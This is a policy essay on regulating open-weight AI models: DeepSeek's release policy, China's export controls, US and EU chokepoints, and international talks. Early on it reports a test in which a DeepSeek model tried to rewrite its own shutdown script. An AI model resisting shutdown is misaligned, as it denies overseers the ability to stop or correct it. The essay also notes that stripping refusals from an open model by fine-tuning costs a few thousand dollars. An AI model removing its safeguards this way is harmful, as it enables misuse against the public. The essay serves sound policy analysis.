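| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

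*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish with the filters of its hosted service removed. The filters can make a large difference. About a week before DeepSeek released its AI risk management policy, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. That test concerned loss of control, but people who download a model also lose any filters against misuse.

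DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability is the most useful of these options for open weights, though it is likely harder for hacking than for biology.

Press accounts of the tests do not mention fine-tuning. Running a model without outside filters leaves its trained refusals in place, but an attacker can remove those too by fine-tuning the model. If the tests left it out, that may matter little for a model like DeepSeek-V3.1, which rarely refused dangerous biology questions. It would matter more if DeepSeek trained a future model to refuse and then counted those refusals as part of its safety margin.

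The tiers also compare each new model with those already public, so they can miss risk that it adds. With GLM-5.3 public, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would be L1, but it could still add risk if it were cheaper to run, as DeepSeek's models have been.

For the same reason, an open-weight developer that stays four months behind closed models will never reach L3. The rule is stricter than that suggests, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed models available through an API. That presumably excludes Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to trusted partners, so DeepSeek's benchmark may be somewhat below the real frontier.

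Much depends on the ethics committee, which has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams and invites outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. But DeepSeek keeps its evaluators separate from the staff who manage releases, and future model cards must set out the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing. Outsiders will be able to judge that reasoning only after the weights are released. 刘 doubts that such voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy also does not bind Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai.

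### Misuse, money or Washington?

Fear of misuse explains part of this. The ministry gives it as the reason for the malicious-code entry, and DeepSeek built its policy around it. It does not explain why open release gets the easiest form of licence. 玉渊谭天 defends that choice by arguing that testing a model for danger costs far less than training one, so open weights let many more researchers and governments find problems. This is true, but nobody can recall released weights when those researchers find a problem.

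Protecting Chinese industry explains the draft better. Manus, a start-up with a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal. 荣 sees the case as an important influence on the new controls. The registration rules closely match it, since they apply when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control. Solar cells and gene therapies are on the same list, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents the whole draft as a way to stop core technology from leaving the country.

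Companies have commercial reasons both to release weights and to withhold them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max to sell access to it. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. At Z.ai, a product director said that openness was the only way into the American market, where people "just don't accept your API" (Cheung and Wang cite the interview). A company could use a policy like DeepSeek's as a respectable reason to keep its best model for paying customers. There is no evidence that DeepSeek wrote its policy for that purpose, but the possibility is relevant to judging any future decision to withhold weights.

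In AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters describes the draft as the latest move to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to its rivalry with Washington. The ministry denies targeting any country. The draft seems intended to keep companies and unpublished technology in China while published models gain users abroad. Automatic licences for open release would let any American laboratory download the weights, which would defeat the draft's purpose if its main aim were to keep Chinese models from Americans. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would also get easier access to some technology.

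Officials could easily tighten these rules. Once they treat the first upload of a restricted model as an export, they can require an ordinary licence instead of an automatic one for a particular class of models. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. It presents this mainly as a way to remove outdated entries, but it could use the same process to make open release harder.

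## Can one government's rules work when weights can be downloaded anywhere?

Chinese officials could make open release harder, but no other government can force them to. Someone in Ohio or Lyon can download a model that a company in Beijing has published, so a country's protection depends partly on the rules of the most permissive country with capable developers. A stricter country bears the full loss of customers and influence but gets only part of the benefit of its restraint.

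Suppose attackers worldwide make 100 attempts a month at one kind of attack, and 25% succeed with the best open-weight model available. An American company has trained a model that would raise the success rate to 30%, and its government persuades it not to publish the weights. Four months later, a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model. The American restraint has prevented:

100 attempts a month × 0.05 × 4 months = 20 successful attacks

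If a fifth of the victims would have been American, the United States has prevented four attacks on itself and 16 on other countries, but its company may have permanently lost customers.

Preventing twenty attacks may be well worth it, and defenders get four more months to patch their systems. But the calculation assumes that the American model was better than anything already public, and the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. The highest-ranked American one was tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report. An American or European ban on a model weaker than GLM-5.3 would prevent few attacks, but China could prevent many with a rule that stopped the next GLM.

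An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send the world's users towards Chinese models. An article in Lawfare disputes the common argument that American rules would give China the lead because it won't restrain its own companies. Both can be right, because a ban on publishing weights drives users to foreign rivals, but a few weeks of testing before release is a small burden on a developer.

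### Controls after a foreign release

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint helps against misuse only if an attacker has to pass through it.

| Point of control | Who has to comply | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign developer | The developer and companies that trade with it | None with existing models, but the next one may be later or weaker |
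| Websites that offer the file | Repositories such as Hugging Face | A short search for another copy |
| Companies that run models or rent out computers | Cloud companies and their customers | A real obstacle, unless the attacker rents abroad or owns the hardware |
| Businesses that use the model | Lawful users | None |
| Chips | Chipmakers, data centres and developers | Little, because running a model takes few chips |

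The United States has already tried acting against one developer by putting Z.ai (called by its older name, Zhipu, in House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies need a licence to send controlled American technology to organisations on the list. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 anyway. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the administration was considering adding Moonshot after the release of Kimi K3. According to SiliconANGLE, a listing would effectively have banned US companies from using a developer's models without a licence. That seems overstated, since Anthropic was able to test GLM-5.3. The list mainly restricts the technology a company can receive, so it has little effect on the models the company releases.

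Financial sanctions could hurt a developer more by cutting the income that helps pay for its next model. Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. But sanctions would also cut off lawful customers, and Semafor reports that Beijing has vowed to retaliate.

The administration has also considered making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hugging Face would then probably remove them, and a hospital's technical staff would lose a convenient and fairly trustworthy source. An attacker could still get them from a Chinese repository or a file-sharing network. Sharma doubts that banning the downloads themselves would be lawful. US sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", and courts do not appear to have decided whether weights qualify. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says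 it is also unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless.

Repositories could take the narrower step of removing versions whose makers have stripped out the safeguards. They already decide which security checks to run and which access restrictions to enforce, as dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out. Removing these versions would hinder people who can only use a ready-made one, but it would not stop a group with some money and skill. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the congressional report, cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% costs $4,400.

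Renting computers is a better chokepoint because few criminals own a server that can run the full GLM-5.3, so many attackers would need to rent one. A company that runs the model for its customers can monitor their requests. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see what customers do with them, but it can check who the customers are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests controlling access to inference (running a finished model) as one of several layers of control.

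Identity checks would be a minor nuisance to a lawful business and a risk to someone planning a crime. They would still miss attackers who use stolen identities, rent computing power from a careless foreign company or run a compressed model on their own hardware. They would hardly affect small biological models. Rules that covered only foreign customers would also miss attackers in the country that wrote the rules. An earlier Just Security article makes this objection to export controls on open models in general.

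Chip controls mostly affect training, which takes far more chips than running a model. Mistral used 3,800 chips to train Large 4, while about ten of the same kind have enough memory to hold all of GLM-5.3. A government might keep thousands of chips from a foreign developer, but it has little hope of keeping ten from a criminal group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours chip controls, and the company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors slowed down. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Chatham House thinks chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers find more efficient methods and a grey market supplies some restricted chips.

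Action against developers and chip supplies can therefore affect future models, and checks on rented computers can hinder some users of existing ones, but restrictions on businesses do neither. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya adds in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that limiting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

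### What the AI Office could order

The EU has more formal authority over Chinese developers than the United States does, because the AI Act also covers foreign developers who upload a general-purpose model to a public repository. If GLM-5.3 is a systemic-risk model, Z.ai must assess and reduce the model's risks, as Mistral would have to for such a model.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Each order would achieve less once copies existed:

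- **Reduce the risk.** The developer could publish a safer version. Careful businesses would switch to it, and attackers would keep the old one.
- **Restrict the model.** The developer could block downloads from European addresses or change the licence for new users. An attacker could appear to be elsewhere or get the file from someone else.
- **Withdraw it.** The developer could delete its own download pages, but other people's copies and adapted versions would remain.
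- **Recall it.** A manufacturer can recall a car by asking owners to bring it back. A developer cannot retrieve or disable a file on a stranger's computer.

The Commission does not treat Hugging Face, the repository, as the model's provider. Officials who wanted it to remove the weights would therefore probably need another law, such as the Digital Services Act, and would have to show that the weights were illegal content.

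A fine might persuade a developer to cooperate before its next release, but the EU would struggle to collect it from a company with no money or property in Europe. A developer that only uploads files has less to lose than one that sells a hosted service to European customers, so it has less reason to be careful and the Act is weaker against it.

Developers also can't protect Europeans by releasing a safer model only in Europe. A car company can build one version to European standards and another for everyone else, because cars are expensive to move. If Z.ai published a heavily filtered model for Europeans and an unfiltered one for other countries, an attacker in Europe would download the unfiltered one. Z.ai would have to meet the EU's standard everywhere to prevent this.

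A developer might instead exclude the EU in its licence. According to the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties, even though it may know little about how the model was trained. This gives businesses a strong reason to avoid the model but makes no difference to an attacker, who will ignore the licence.

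The AI Office can do the most before a model's weights are uploaded, but to act then, it needs foreign developers to notify it of large training runs. They have less reason to do so if they expect no penalty.

### The House report on Chinese models

Much of the debate in Washington is about where models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone networks bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

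Chinese models are widely used. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that their share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Airbnb told the committees that it uses Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

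The chairs raise two kinds of worry. One is that a Chinese model might harm the business that uses it, for example through biased answers, insecure code or dependence on a supplier that answers to Beijing. The other is that anyone, anywhere, might use an open-weight model to attack someone else. Most of their recommendations, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises, address the first:

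| Recommendation | Effect on risks to businesses that use Chinese models | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Reduces them | None |
| Set a standard for stating a model's origin, and require an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's AI components | Lets buyers see what they are using | None |
| Build an American open-weight alternative | Reduces dependence | None, or gives them another model |
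| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | May find backdoors and other flaws | None directly, but defenders learn what to expect |
| Share information about threats and strengthen defences | Helps | Makes attacks with any model harder |

Labels would let buyers see which model a product is built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. A bank that wants to avoid Chinese models cannot do so if it doesn't know which products contain them. But labels would have no effect on criminals, who want the most useful model wherever it comes from.

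A model's origin also doesn't determine where data goes. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on US-based infrastructure, so using them does not in itself send customers' data to Alibaba. Running a model on US servers would not remove a backdoor in its weights, so the chairs have a good case for testing Chinese models in sensitive settings.

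An attack in South Korea shows why the two worries need different remedies. Someone broke into several of the country's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks. The link to an open-weight developer is clearer here than in the Taiwan case, where the model was unknown, though the attacker could have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of a private copy.

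The restrictions already in force have the same limitation. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems in October 2026. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures may protect agencies and inform businesses, but they don't restrict foreign attackers.

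*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the United States make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. Lawful users might well switch to these models, but attackers would choose whichever model helped them most. A safer American model would therefore protect against misuse only if Chinese developers copied its safeguards or stopped releasing more dangerous models. A strong American open-weight model could even add to the risk of misuse.

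A rule aimed at misuse would apply to dangerous models from any country. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes this position. It opposes bans on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. American officials could enforce such a requirement against an American developer before release, but they would need Beijing's help to enforce it against a Chinese developer.

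### Prospects for joint rules

The United Nations has begun to study the problem through UNIDIR, its disarmament research institute. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published in November 2026, examines how open-source AI is spreading among malicious non-state groups and why policy has not kept pace. However, UNIDIR cannot make rules that bind governments.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, could provide a starting point. It requires every country to have laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology. Governments could agree that it covers models with a proven ability to help make such weapons. They would still have to decide what counts as proof, and the resolution does not cover hacking.

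Talks between the United States and China have dealt less with released weights. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, Hedlin complained that open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention". Axios reported that the summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

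Public accounts of these talks do not appear to mention open weights. Human control would not prevent misuse, since a criminal who directs GLM-5.3 to attack a bank is the human in control. The incident channel could be more useful, because if investigators traced an attack to a Chinese model, American officials could explain the model's role to their Chinese counterparts before its developer released a more capable one.

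There are good reasons to doubt that the American and Chinese governments will agree on limits. Open release helps China compensate for its shortage of chips and gain users abroad. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, promotes open-source collaboration as well as safety. Some Americans want confrontation. Another Just Security article opposes a ban on Chinese models but calls for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". Chinese officials are unlikely to hold back a popular model at the request of a government that is trying to weaken its developer. Even if the two countries agreed, a developer elsewhere could catch up and publish its own weights.

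The hopeful view is that governments could build on what they already do separately. An article from the Centre for Future Generations calls for today's voluntary guidance and early laws, such as the AI Act, to converge on standards that both developers and officials accept. Few companies can train a leading open-weight model, so an agreement would need only a few participants. The US and Chinese governments also both have reason to fear criminals and terrorists, and China's commerce ministry cited non-state actors in its draft export controls.

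A joint rule could begin by requiring developers to offer a model only as a service for a minimum period while several countries' institutes test it. Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral have each held weights back for 11 days to about three weeks, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 during such a period. Governments would find it much harder to agree on which results should stop a release. Even without that agreement, they could share the results, which would give banks and software companies in every country some warning before the weights came out.
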